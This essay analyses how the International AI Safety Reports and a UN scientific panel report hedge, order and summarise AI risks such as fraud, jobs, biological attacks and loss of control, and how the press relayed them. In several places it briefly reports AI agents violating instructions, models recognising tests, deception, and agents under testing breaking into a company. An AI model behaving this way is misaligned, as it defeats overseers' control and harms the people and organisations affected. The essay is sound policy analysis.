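Researchers may disagree about the facts behind a risk, such as what AI systems can do today. They may also accept the same facts but disagree about how large the harm will be or when it will come. Some may doubt that it can happen at all. The fuller summary in the same edition shows a different kind of uncertainty for each of the four risks.

| Risk | Main open question in 2024 |
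|---|---|
| Jobs | Size: how far new jobs would make up for lost ones |
| Hacking | Facts and timing: whether AI could automate sophisticated attacks as well as simple deception |
| Biological attacks | Facts: whether AI made pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did |
| Loss of control | Possibility and timing: whether future systems could escape control, when, and how hard prevention would be |

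An official would respond differently to each kind of question. A government can pay for a study to settle a factual question. If only the size of the harm is in doubt, it can prepare a plan it can scale up or down. If people doubt that the harm is possible, the official needs to know which step of the argument they reject.

Bengio's explanation, that researchers expect different precautions and different rates of AI progress, again covers all four risks at once. The preliminary report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more specific about one disagreement. It describes a survey in which economists, AI researchers and forecasters estimated AI's effect on American productivity. Most of their disagreement remained even when they considered the same scenario for AI progress. The Panel concludes that they disagree about how labour markets will absorb AI rather than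 whether AI will advance, so better forecasts of AI capabilities probably won't settle the question.

The 2024 highlights do separate some documented harms from the four debated risks. In the previous bullet point, Bengio writes that AI "can also cause harm" through scams, biased decisions and privacy violations, and he doesn't call these debated. But "can" doesn't make clear that these harms have already happened. He is clearer in the fuller summary, where he calls harm from fake content "relatively well-documented" and bias "well-evidenced".

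### How the wording changed

Bengio makes the distinction more clearly in the key findings of the 2025 edition. He describes scams, fake intimate images, biased outputs and several other harms as "already well established", and says that evidence of additional risks is "gradually emerging". He gives the same four examples of additional risks as in 2024, in the same order.

These four risks still share one qualification, which is now about timing. Bengio writes that some experts think such risks are decades away, while others think AI could harm whole societies within a few years. The qualification fits loss of control but not hacking, because he also reports that state-sponsored attackers are already exploring the use of AI to survey their targets.

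The executive summaries of the three most recent reports also discuss the risks separately. The table quotes the 2025 report by Bengio, the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, and the preliminary report by the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

| Risk | Safety Report, 2025 | Safety Report, 2026 | UN preliminary report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | "reliable statistics on the frequency of these incidents are still lacking" | "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited" | "may allow novice private actors to use AI in malicious ways" |
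| Jobs | "many people could lose their current jobs" | "some signs of declining demand for early-career workers" | "AI risks widening inequality, displacing workers" |
| Biological attacks | "some ability to provide instructions and troubleshooting guidance" | "could not exclude the possibility that these models could assist novices" | The same phrase as for fraud |
| Loss of control | "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur" | "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" | "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" |

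The wording on jobs has improved most. In 2025, Bengio wrote that jobs might be lost and noted that many economists expected new jobs to offset the losses. A year later, Bengio and colleagues identified which workers seemed to be affected and reported that early evidence showed no effect on overall employment. The wording on fraud was already good and hardly changed. Both editions make clear that the crime happens and that only its extent is unknown.

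The changes for biological attacks are mixed. The 2026 phrase identifies who was worried (the developers) and about whom (novices), but it has three hedges: the developers "could not exclude" a "possibility" that models "could" help. In 2025, Bengio reported that an AI system had sometimes written better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access. An official can learn more from that result than from the 2026 phrase.

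In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues assert that current systems can't escape control, a view that Bengio attributed to a "broad consensus" in 2024 and 2025. They also leave out the range of opinion about future loss of control that Bengio gave in 2025, when he wrote that some experts saw it as a modest-likelihood risk that deserved attention because it could be so severe. Someone who reads only the 2026 summary won't learn that experts disagree about how likely it is.

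Of the three, the UN Panel's executive summary has the clearest case of uniform hedging. The Panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk may lead to catastrophe. For example, it says AI may allow novices to do harm in areas "such as fraud, social engineering, cybersecurity, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation". The same "may" covers voice-cloning scams, which criminals already carry out, and biological attacks, which nobody is known to have carried out with AI's help. The Panel may have meant only that novices could become more dangerous in all these areas, which is a forecast even for fraud. But readers who don't already know which of these harms have been documented can't tell from this wording.

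In the same paragraph, the Panel writes that "evidence is accumulating of cases where" AI agents "already violate" their instructions. That is accurate, but it makes the problem of control sound better documented than fraud. The body of the report could reinforce this impression, because it lists jobs and biological misuse, but not loss of control, among the areas where the Panel can't yet draw confident conclusions. But the Panel calls these areas examples, so the omission doesn't mean it considers the evidence on loss of control strong.

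### The original charge of false balance

People usually accuse journalists, not scientists, of false balance. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. They read a random sample of 636 of the 3,543 news articles they found. For the 340 that dealt with whether humans contribute to warming, they recorded how each treated the two sides.

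| Treatment | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 53% |
| Both sides, with the emphasis on human causes | 35% |
| Both sides, with the emphasis on doubts about human causes | 6% |
| Human causes only | 6% |

Boykoff and Boykoff used "bias" to mean a gap between the coverage and the scientific consensus, which they took mainly from IPCC reports. By that standard, the articles in the second group came closest to the science, and the balanced majority misrepresented it. The gap was statistically significant in every year from 1990 onwards. They cited earlier research suggesting that reporters present both sides because they lack the time or expertise to check which is right, and didn't accuse reporters of a political slant.

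Two posts on the same blog criticised the study. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), which credits the point to Roger Pielke Jr., objects that surveys showed Americans already accepted the scientific consensus, so the coverage may have misled fewer people than the study implies. *boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a real problem but criticises the study for mixing up what scientists have found with what governments should do. Boykoff and Boykoff had also coded whether articles favoured mandatory action or a voluntary approach, and a consensus on the causes of warming doesn't settle that choice.

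The comparison with AI reports is only partly right. The newspapers gave equal standing to two answers to the same question, one of which had little scientific support. In the 2024 highlights, Bengio applied the same qualification to four different questions, and doing so didn't promote any discredited view.

Boykoff and Boykoff could also measure the newspapers against an outside standard, the IPCC's reports. Experts have no comparable consensus about future loss of control. Some consider it implausible and others consider it likely, so a panel that calls it debated is describing the field correctly, and leaving out either group would be misleading. A panel would repeat the newspapers' mistake only where the record is settled, for example by writing that researchers debate whether criminals use AI for fraud.

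Readers can, however, check a panel's short summary against its fuller text. If the writers distinguish several risks in the body but give them all the same hedge in the highlights, the highlights are misleading by the panel's own account. The 2024 sentence fails this check, but only mildly, because the better-documented harms were in a separate bullet point. *boykoff revisited* quotes a passage on the same problem in climate coverage, which says the media shouldn't treat all aspects of climate change equally, because scientists agree strongly on some and have worthwhile disagreements about others.

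### How the IPCC separates confidence from likelihood

Climate scientists have tried to solve this problem with calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary in which each word for confidence or likelihood has a stated meaning. In 2010, the IPCC gave its writers guidance on using such a vocabulary. According to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which uses IPCC statements as test data, IPCC writers consider the amount and quality of the evidence for a statement and how far experts agree, then choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high.

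The IPCC states likelihood separately from confidence, on a scale where "likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%. Scientists can therefore be highly confident that something is unlikely, such as a large asteroid hitting the Earth this century. They can also have too little confidence to say how likely something is, which is roughly the case for loss of control over AI.

From the phrase "debated among researchers", a reader learns only that agreement is low, not how much evidence there is or how probable the event is. Researchers disagree about both jobs and loss of control, but economists have millions of payroll records to study, while the dispute over lasting loss of control is mostly about inference. An official deciding whether more data would help needs to know which kind of dispute it is.

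IPCC writers seem to have accepted the confidence scale. *Don't Think Twice!* cites a 2020 analysis by Janzwood that found broad adoption across chapters and reports. But the paper also notes that the writers largely left very low confidence statements out of the final reports because they had too little evidence. An AI panel that did the same would probably drop the most speculative dangers, repeating the IPCC's 2007 mistake over the ice sheets. The panel would do better to keep such statements, clearly labelled, whenever the harm would be severe.

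Readers may also take "low confidence" to mean that the panel did poor work. Risk scientists use the term "strength of knowledge" for how well-founded an assessment's conclusions are. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) says this information is meant to help decision makers choose, for example, between acting and gathering more data, and doesn't reflect the overall quality of the assessment. A panel could explain this in one sentence beside its key to the confidence levels.

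### Rewriting the 2024 sentence

Bengio could have given each of the four risks its own qualification without any new research. This version uses only what the fuller summary of the 2024 edition already contained:

> AI could cost many people their jobs, although many economists expect new jobs to offset some or all of the losses. Attackers can use AI to scale up deception such as phishing, but there is no substantial evidence that it can automate sophisticated attacks. The few available studies do not clearly show that AI makes biological pathogens easier to obtain than the internet does, but larger future threats are hard to rule out. Researchers broadly agree that current AI is not capable of escaping human control, but disagree about whether future AI could do so, when, and how hard it would be to prevent.

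The passage contains no probabilities, but an official can learn much more from it about where the uncertainty lies. It is also easier to correct than "debated among researchers", which could remain true for decades. The passage's second sentence was out of date by late 2025, after a developer reported that attackers had automated most of an intrusion, and anyone following the news could have seen that it needed revising.

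### Errors in both directions

People on the ethics side and the safety side could each object to the same uniform hedge.

From the ethics side, the danger is that cautious wording makes a recorded harm look doubtful. An official who reads that AI "may" help people commit fraud could reasonably decide to wait for evidence, even though that evidence already exists and victims have already lost money.

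The same wording can also make a conjecture look more solid than it is. The 2025 key findings applied the phrase "gradually emerging" to both hacking and loss of control. There were already reports of real attackers using AI, while for loss of control there were early signs of some of the necessary capabilities. A reader who knew about the attackers might have assumed there was similar evidence for loss of control.

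Someone concerned with AI safety would worry more that using the same hedge for every risk makes a grave danger look routine. Researchers debate the likelihood of many things that no government needs to prepare for. If some experts think a permanent loss of control is likely, the official needs to know what would happen if they are right, and the word "debated" doesn't convey that. Bengio's 2025 wording on loss of control was better because it mentioned the severity as well as the disagreement.

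The error a reader makes probably depends on what they already believed. Someone sure that AI-enabled fraud is real may take the other items on the list more seriously, while someone who thinks loss of control is fanciful may start to doubt the whole list. The experiments on lists and headlines didn't vary the hedges, so they don't show how large either effect is.

### The case for uniform wording

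Panels have some good reasons to use the same phrase for every risk, and one is consistency. When different specialists write different sections, their wording may vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence. In the 2024 edition, for example, Bengio reports no "substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated cyber tasks and no "strong evidence" that current systems pose a biological risk. Readers may wonder whether "substantial" is a lower bar than "strong", but the summary doesn't define either word. Without definitions, varied wording can be as uninformative as uniform wording, and may be worse if readers see a ranking that nobody intended. This is a good argument for calibrated language, which uses defined terms consistently while letting the wording vary with the evidence.

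A shared hedge is also easier to agree on, which may explain vague wording where a panel is deadlocked. But it doesn't explain why the highlights of the 2024 edition were vaguer than its fuller summary. All 75 contributors could accept "debated among researchers", whatever they thought of each risk. They also produced the fuller summary, which described each risk separately, so they had evidently found more specific wording that they could publish.

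If a panel calls one risk "likely" and another "possible", readers may think it has measured both. This false precision is a serious concern with probabilities, especially for loss of control, but a panel can say what kind of evidence exists without giving any. Where it has grounds for a number, it can give a range to show how unsure it is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information at between 25% and 50%, instead of at exactly 40%.

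Space is a more practical constraint. The original sentence has 38 words and the rewritten passage has just over 100, which is a lot for one bullet point. But a shorter version is possible:

AI may eliminate many jobs, though perhaps without a net loss. It can help with simple cyberattacks. Studies have not clearly shown that it helps people obtain pathogens. It cannot yet escape human control, though experts disagree about whether it ever could.

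This 41-word version omits the warning about future biological threats and the dispute over timing, so it's worse than the longer passage but still more informative than the original.

### Testing the wording

A panel can check for uniform hedging by asking whether a reader could rank the risks by strength of evidence from the wording alone. For a quicker check, an editor can swap the names of two risks in a sentence and see whether it is still as accurate. In the 2024 highlights, any of the four risks could be swapped this way, so readers learn nothing about any one of them from the hedge. In the 2026 summary, a swap could produce the claim that developers could not exclude the possibility that AI might help with fraud, which would be plainly wrong.

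For a fuller test, the panel would first record its own ranking of the four risks by strength of evidence, using something like the ladder from argument to measured prevalence. Someone would then replace the name of each risk with a letter, remove other giveaways such as "pathogens", and ask people outside the field to rank the passages from best to least documented. Four risks make six pairs, and a reader who guessed would put three of them in the right order on average. The wording conveys the differences in evidence if readers get nearly all six right, but not if they do little better than guessing.

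The recent summaries would probably get quite different results:

- **2025 key findings:** readers could separate fraud from the other three risks but couldn't put those three in order.
- **2026 executive summary:** readers could probably recover the whole order, from "well-documented" fraud, through "some signs" of an effect on jobs and a biological risk that developers "could not exclude", to a loss of control that current systems "lack the capabilities" to cause.
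- **UN executive summary:** readers would find fraud and biological attacks tied, and might well rank loss of control above both.

The test can't show that the panel's own order is right. It also doesn't show whether readers understand how bad each harm would be, so the panel should ask them to rank the passages by severity too. If readers put loss of control last on both lists, they have probably mistaken weak evidence for a small danger, and the writers should state the possible consequences more plainly.

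## Choosing what goes into the summary

Many people who use an assessment report read only its summary. At the launch of the UN Panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a South African reporter said "I'm just reading from the report" before quoting two sentences from the first paragraph of the executive summary, according to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript of the press conference.

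Summarising also changes the proportions of a report. The 2026 Safety Report gives loss of control eight pages and jobs five, but its executive summary gives each one short paragraph. Writers who don't give the risks roughly equal space in a summary have to decide which ones get more, and readers see that decision first.

### Three summaries compared

In the highlights of the 2024 interim Safety Report, Bengio put harms AI can already cause in one bullet point and four debated risks in the next. In the 2026 executive summary, Bengio and colleagues sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began its summary with a paragraph mostly about documented harms. The second paragraph, which opens with "Looking ahead", covers possible catastrophes, and a short third one covers the unequal distribution of risks, wealth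 and power.

| Risk | 2024 highlights | 2026 Safety Report summary | UN summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | In the bullet point on present harms | Own paragraph | One word in a list under "Looking ahead" |
| Discrimination | In the bullet point on present harms | Absent | Not named |
| Jobs | One of four debated risks | Own paragraph | One sentence, under governance |
| Biological attacks | One of four debated risks | Own paragraph | One word in the same list as fraud |
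| Loss of control | One of four debated risks | Own paragraph | Four sentences under "Looking ahead" |

The 2024 highlights compress the most, covering in one sentence four risks that fill nine pages of the body. The 2026 format is the most useful of the three because an official can look up one risk and find what the panel knows about it.

The three paragraphs on risk in the UN summary total 315 words. Loss of control gets 86 of these, or 27%. The erosion of trustworthy information gets 40, chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs get 25, sexual abuse images and deepfakes get 23, and documented cyberattacks get 14. In the body of the report, the main items on loss of control, deception and models that recognise tests total about 190 words, and the summary keeps nearly half that length. It reduces about five pages on information and democracy to 40 words.

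The Panel may have had a good reason for this. A summary can reasonably favour the risks readers most need to hear about, and a permanent loss of control would be worse than most of the other harms on the list. But the Panel gives no reason, so an official can't tell whether the 86 words reflect a judgement about severity or just how the drafting went.

### Checking a summary against the body

Comparing a summary with the full text makes some faults easy to find, such as a summary item with no matching section. The Panel names fraud in its executive summary but never in the body. The closest passage there is a single sentence about scams on mobile money platforms in East Africa, so an official looking for more on AI-enabled fraud would find almost nothing.

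The body covers discrimination in several places, including an item on the right to non-discrimination, but the summary mentions only that many harms fall on "already disadvantaged populations".

A summary can also drop qualifications. The Panel's summary says that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". The body puts the figure at roughly 60%, compares 2018 with 1940, and covers only the United States. Because the summary omits the country, a minister elsewhere could mistake an American finding for a global one.

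In another case, the summary states that automated chemistry laboratories made materials discovery more than ten times faster. According to the body, the tenfold gain was in data throughput, the amount of data a laboratory produces in a given time. A laboratory could collect data ten times as fast without finding useful materials ten times as fast.

The Panel probably made these slips out of haste. Its co-chair Maria Ressa said at the press conference that it wrote the report in about a month and a half. The Panel did keep the qualification on another figure in the same paragraph, writing that AI "may have" cut the work of screening scientific papers by roughly 60% "in some research settings".

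An editor who didn't write the summary could catch most of these errors by noting the page that supports each sentence and checking whether the number, place, date, condition or thing measured differs between the two. If no page supports a sentence, either the sentence should be cut or the supporting material should be added to the body. The editor should also look through the body's headings for risks that the summary omits and ask why they were left out.

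### How "catastrophic harm" reached the headlines

Journalists condense the report further and also draw on material outside it. In July 2026, several headlines about the preliminary report used the phrase "catastrophic harm", including those of Kawamori's article and Shein's (2026) *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, written for the technology site eWeek. The UN's own news service, UN News (2026), used "Better world or catastrophic harm?" as a subheading in its launch story.

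The phrase "a potential for catastrophic harm" occurs once in the report, at the end of the section on AI agents, where the Panel says that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should help ensure that society doesn't build systems with such a potential. The executive summary has "catastrophic outcomes" instead.

The news stories quote a statement by Bengio in the United Nations (2026) press release rather than either passage. He said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". The summary's sentence about guarantees is much narrower. It says there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions, which an agent can do without hurting anyone.

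Only some of the other launch material repeated the summary's language about catastrophe. At the press conference, Bengio repeated the summary's sentence about "catastrophic outcomes" almost exactly. The Secretary-General's remarks, in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), contain no form of the word "catastrophe". In a joint message quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026), the co-chairs warned of "risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated".

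Bengio's statement changed as others reported it. Le Poidevin, writing for Reuters, quoted him by name but attributed the warning in her first sentence to the Panel as a whole. Business Standard ran her story in India as *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), so the warning now seemed to come from the report. A week after the launch, Shein called it the assessment's "startling conclusion", under a headline saying that AI "could cause" such harm. Scientists might be unable to guarantee that something won't happen even if they think it very unlikely, but "could cause" sounds more like a positive finding.

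Shein also quotes the report as saying that most countries depend on systems they can't "fully control". The Panel wrote "fully adapt to local context", which is a point about inequality between countries.

The journalists had grounds for mentioning catastrophe, though. Business Standard's headline is close to the summary's statement that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Bengio's statement is also a defensible inference from a report that finds no reliable way to control highly autonomous systems.

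The co-chair quoted in the press release was speaking for himself. Ressa told reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty scientists had to agree on it. A co-chair's quotation presumably doesn't need their agreement, yet it was the sentence journalists most wanted. A panel could reduce the confusion by building the release around sentences from the summary and labelling anything stronger as the speaker's own view.

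### What a sample of the coverage shows

The first ten results of a news search for the report's name, covering 30 June 2026 onwards, came from seven outlets, and none of the ten headlines included "catastrophic". This is a fairer sample than a search for "catastrophic harm", which finds stories that use the phrase and so can't show how common such headlines were.

Two of the seven headlines simply announced the report: Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) and that of the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News (2026). Three were about governments falling behind or running out of time: WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* and Euronews' *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (2026). dpa-AFX took its headline, *UN Experts' First Global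 AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, from Ressa's statement in the press release. The seventh, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026), was for a commentary.

At least three of the seven outlets (Xinhua, dpa-AFX and Shorouk News) quoted or paraphrased Bengio's warning further down in their stories. Catastrophe was part of the coverage, but this sample doesn't support the claim that it dominated the headlines, or firmly rule it out. Even if the seven headlines had been a random sample, the word could be missing from all of them and still appear in up to about a third of all headlines. A larger count should treat copies of a wire story as one, since sites such as GDN Online ran the same Reuters text.

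The stories also show how much journalists rely on summaries. dpa-AFX lists six of the Panel's warnings, all from the executive summary. It starts with agents that violate instructions, although the Panel put documented harms first, and it leaves out sexual abuse images. Engadget keeps closer to the Panel's order, putting deepfakes, false information and cyberattacks before the difficulty of controlling AI.

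Some journalists seem to have used a version even shorter than the summary. Engadget quotes the Panel as writing that AI "could deepen inequality, spread misinformation, threaten human rights", but those words aren't in the report. WAM uses the same words, along with sentences that match UNRIC's *AI explained* (2026), an explainer from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, so the explainer needs the same checks as the summary.

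News reports dropped more qualifications. In the summary, the Panel writes that AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". dpa-AFX left out the condition and printed the rest as a prediction. Reuters turned one study's finding about "certain software tasks" into a statement about the complexity of AI's tasks in general. Panels can't prevent this, but they can make it less likely by putting the doubt in the main verb. If the Panel had written that agents "could soon" complete such tasks, the sentence would have been accurate even without the condition.

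### Choosing an order and a rule for inclusion

A summary can order the risks by strength of evidence, by severity or by when the harm might occur. Ordering by evidence relies on what a scientific panel is best placed to judge, but it puts loss of control last, where a hurried reader may miss it. Ordering by severity puts loss of control near the top, but the panel must first decide whether severity means the worst single event or the total harm.

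The UN Panel orders risks by time, which seems the most natural order, but many risks have both a present and a future form. The paragraph that begins "Looking ahead" includes two things that already happen, fraud and AI agents violating instructions. Cyberattacks appear in both that paragraph and the one on documented harms.

Separate lists for present and possible harms make the distinction hard to miss. Their main problem is that a risk such as cyberattacks belongs in both, so the writers must either split it or put all of it in a list where part of it doesn't belong. With one list, they can say in each item which part has happened and which part is inference. For an AI panel, one list ordered by strength of evidence is probably best, provided that each item also describes the possible severity and a sentence at the top explains the order.

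The UN Panel also needs a rule for which risks get an item in the summary, but it doesn't state one. McNeil argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity always reflects political assumptions, even when a panel claims to be balanced. Stating the rule would let people see those assumptions and object to them, though it wouldn't remove them.

A simple rule would be to give one summary item to each risk that has its own section in the body, and to no other risk. The 2026 Safety Report already fits this rule. The UN Panel organises the body of its report by domain, so it would first have had to list the risks it had assessed. It would then have noticed that its summary included fraud, which had no section, and omitted discrimination.

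### A table for the summary

A table makes it harder to include a kind of information for some risks but omit it for others. The table below uses the evidence available in October 2026 and lists the risks from best documented to least. The order doesn't indicate how much each risk matters.

| Risk | Evidence | Possible severity | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Tests have measured unfair treatment by particular systems | People lose jobs, loans or fair hearings | How much harm it does across a whole country |
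| Jobs | Young Americans in exposed occupations have fallen behind | Many people lose income for years | Whether AI caused the gap |
| Fraud | Many recorded cases | Victims lose their savings, and the total could be very large | How many victims there are and how much they lose |
| Biological weapons | AI helps novices with written tasks; results for laboratory work are inconclusive | Millions of deaths | Whether AI helps a novice enough to complete a weapon |
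| Loss of control | AI agents have attacked a company, but people halted them | Permanent and possibly worldwide | Whether future systems could stop people from regaining control |

A full version of the table should also have a column of page numbers, so that readers can find the evidence for each row and editors can spot rows that have none. A risk without good studies should still have a row, as in medicine's GRADE tables. Below the table, the panel could list the subjects it hasn't assessed.

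The table has no column for probability because experts disagree so much about the risks in the last two rows that a single figure for either would be misleading. Without one, a reader who sees "millions of deaths" may assume that the panel thinks them likely, so the text beside the table should describe the range of expert opinion on each of those two risks.

Like short paragraphs, short table cells lose qualifications. The row on jobs doesn't mention that total employment rose in the same American data, and "many recorded cases" covers both a single stolen payment and a transfer of millions. The writers should check each cell against the body as carefully as they check each sentence, especially since a journalist may copy one row without the rest.

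## The objection that catastrophic risks displace documented harms

A summary table with one row per risk gives permanent loss of control as much room as discrimination. Many people on the ethics side would object, because they think catastrophic risks take attention, money and credibility away from harms that AI systems already cause. The objection combines four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

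- Attention and money are limited, so whatever goes to catastrophic risks doesn't go to documented harms.
- Conjecture gains standing when it appears beside evidence.
- Distant scenarios suit AI companies that would rather avoid liability for what their products do now.
- The people AI already harms have little say in what experts and governments discuss.

Critics first made most of these points about open letters, press coverage and a summit, so each needs checking again before anyone applies it to an assessment report.

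### Where the objection comes from

On 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Bengio. Three days later, Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, replied in a statement published by the DAIR Institute (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way, including worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

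That June, *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) highlights the editorial's complaints that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

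In October 2023, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, about the coming AI summit at Bletchley Park. They included Amnesty International and trade union bodies that represent tens of millions of workers. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that they called the summit "a closed door event" and said it focused too much on speculation. The harms they cited were workers being fired by an algorithm and borrowers being unfairly profiled because of their identity or postcode.

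Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and the philosopher Seth Lazar asked for something different in *Science* that July. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they argued against a narrow technical approach to AI safety and wanted researchers to study AI systems together with the social systems around them. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes a passage in which they said that making advanced AI safe also means protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. They were asking to widen the subject, which a panel could do without cutting anything on catastrophes.

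Some people on the safety side feared displacement too, and saw that request as a threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that he suspected bias researchers of broadening the term "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". The dispute over the term also affects what readers expect from a document called the *International AI Safety Report*. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a simple definition that counts any research aimed at reducing harm from AI as safety research. An edition with no section on bias is incomplete by that definition, but Yudkowsky would probably say that bias belongs in a different report.

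A more recent version of the objection comes from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously but think superintelligence gets "outsized attention". Their main target is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Someone who multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by all future generations gets a number no present harm can match. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two perspectives will stay at odds as long as one side uses a method that always overrides the other. Neither AI panel says it divides its pages by expected loss with future generations counted, though the objection would be serious against a panel that did.

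### Limited attention and money

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the fullest case for this claim in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. Calling all AI risks priorities, as supporters of action on extinction often do, doesn't settle which ones should come first. Richards and colleagues want governments not to rank extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but they don't call for research on it to stop.

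Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising existential risk may make known harms harder to deal with, but that the reverse isn't true. For example, a government worried about an uncontrollable AI might restrict the release of open-source models, which could make it harder to keep the industry transparent and competitive. By contrast, work on detecting manipulation by today's systems would also help with later ones.

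The examples are reasonable, but they don't establish an asymmetry. Swoboda and colleagues mention removing bias and toxic content from training data, but some people who worry about extinction would expect this not to reduce that risk at all. A ministry that spends its budget on cleaning data has less to spend on controlling AI agents, and vice versa.

Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed to AI safety research. This funding displaced work on present harms only if some of it would otherwise have gone to that work. A donor who cares mainly about extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics instead.

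Swoboda and colleagues tested the whole objection by rebuilding it as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Executives dominate policy discussions and push for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws about future AI.

The other premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, the researchers asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They found the argument "largely unsupported". In California, for instance, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The researchers still accepted that some distraction is possible, because measures against one kind of risk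 may do little about another.

Their evidence shows that politicians kept working on present harms, but it can't show whether they would have done more if nobody had been talking about extinction. Two of the seven researchers have a connection to the dispute. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and Carina Prunkl became a lead writer of the 2026 Safety Report. This doesn't make their reasoning wrong, but critics of that report may want researchers without such connections to check it.

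According to a commentary from Brookings, an American think tank, policymakers moved away from existential risks at the Paris summit in 2025. If those risks had been drawing attention away from discrimination and fraud, we would expect governments to have done more about both after the summit. A researcher could roughly test this by counting bills, regulators' staff and research grants before and after Paris, although other political changes in the same period would make the result hard to interpret.

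### Conjecture beside evidence

After the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton spoke publicly about the dangers of AI in 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". Loi and colleagues similarly argue that readers may place too much trust in a percentage from a survey of experts' guesses about superintelligence, because it looks like a measured frequency.

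Documented harms may also seem smaller when they are presented beside possible catastrophes. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes misinformation and threats to privacy as looking "inconsequential when stacked up against human annihilation". Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines found no consistent sign of this effect among individual readers, but they didn't test expert reports.

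Officials have good reason to trust a panel of scientists, so conjecture may seem more credible in a panel's report than in a newspaper. Critics who worry about this should first ask for clear labels on the evidence, because the length of the section on catastrophic risks probably isn't the main problem. They may even want a longer section, since a one-line warning rests entirely on the panel's authority.

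### What suits the companies

Loi and colleagues argue that longtermists concentrate on "risks that don't threaten current business models or investor returns". Companies would lose their profits only if AI became uncontrollable, and by then profits would no longer matter. A company can also fund safety research and look responsible without paying for the harm its products do today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies would choose this strategy. Tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products, and a company that frightens politicians is likely to face more regulation. Some people in the industry also emphasize present harms instead. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserve full attention, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay with Richards, is a vice president at Google. Either argument can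 help companies, since talk of the distant future may delay claims for damages and talk of present harms may delay limits on building larger models.

Knowing who benefits from a claim is a reason to watch who can influence a report, though it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Bengio excluded the private sector from drafting the 2024 interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. Two years later, several leading AI developers reviewed that year's draft. If the Safety Report team published the companies' comments and its replies, outsiders could see whether any company had asked for more on loss of control or less on fraud.

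The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders", and that people lose sight of this when they describe AI systems as independent minds. A panel can name the company responsible in a few extra words. For example, it can write "agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face" instead of "AI agents broke into Hugging Face", which leaves out who was running them.

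### Who is missing from the drafting

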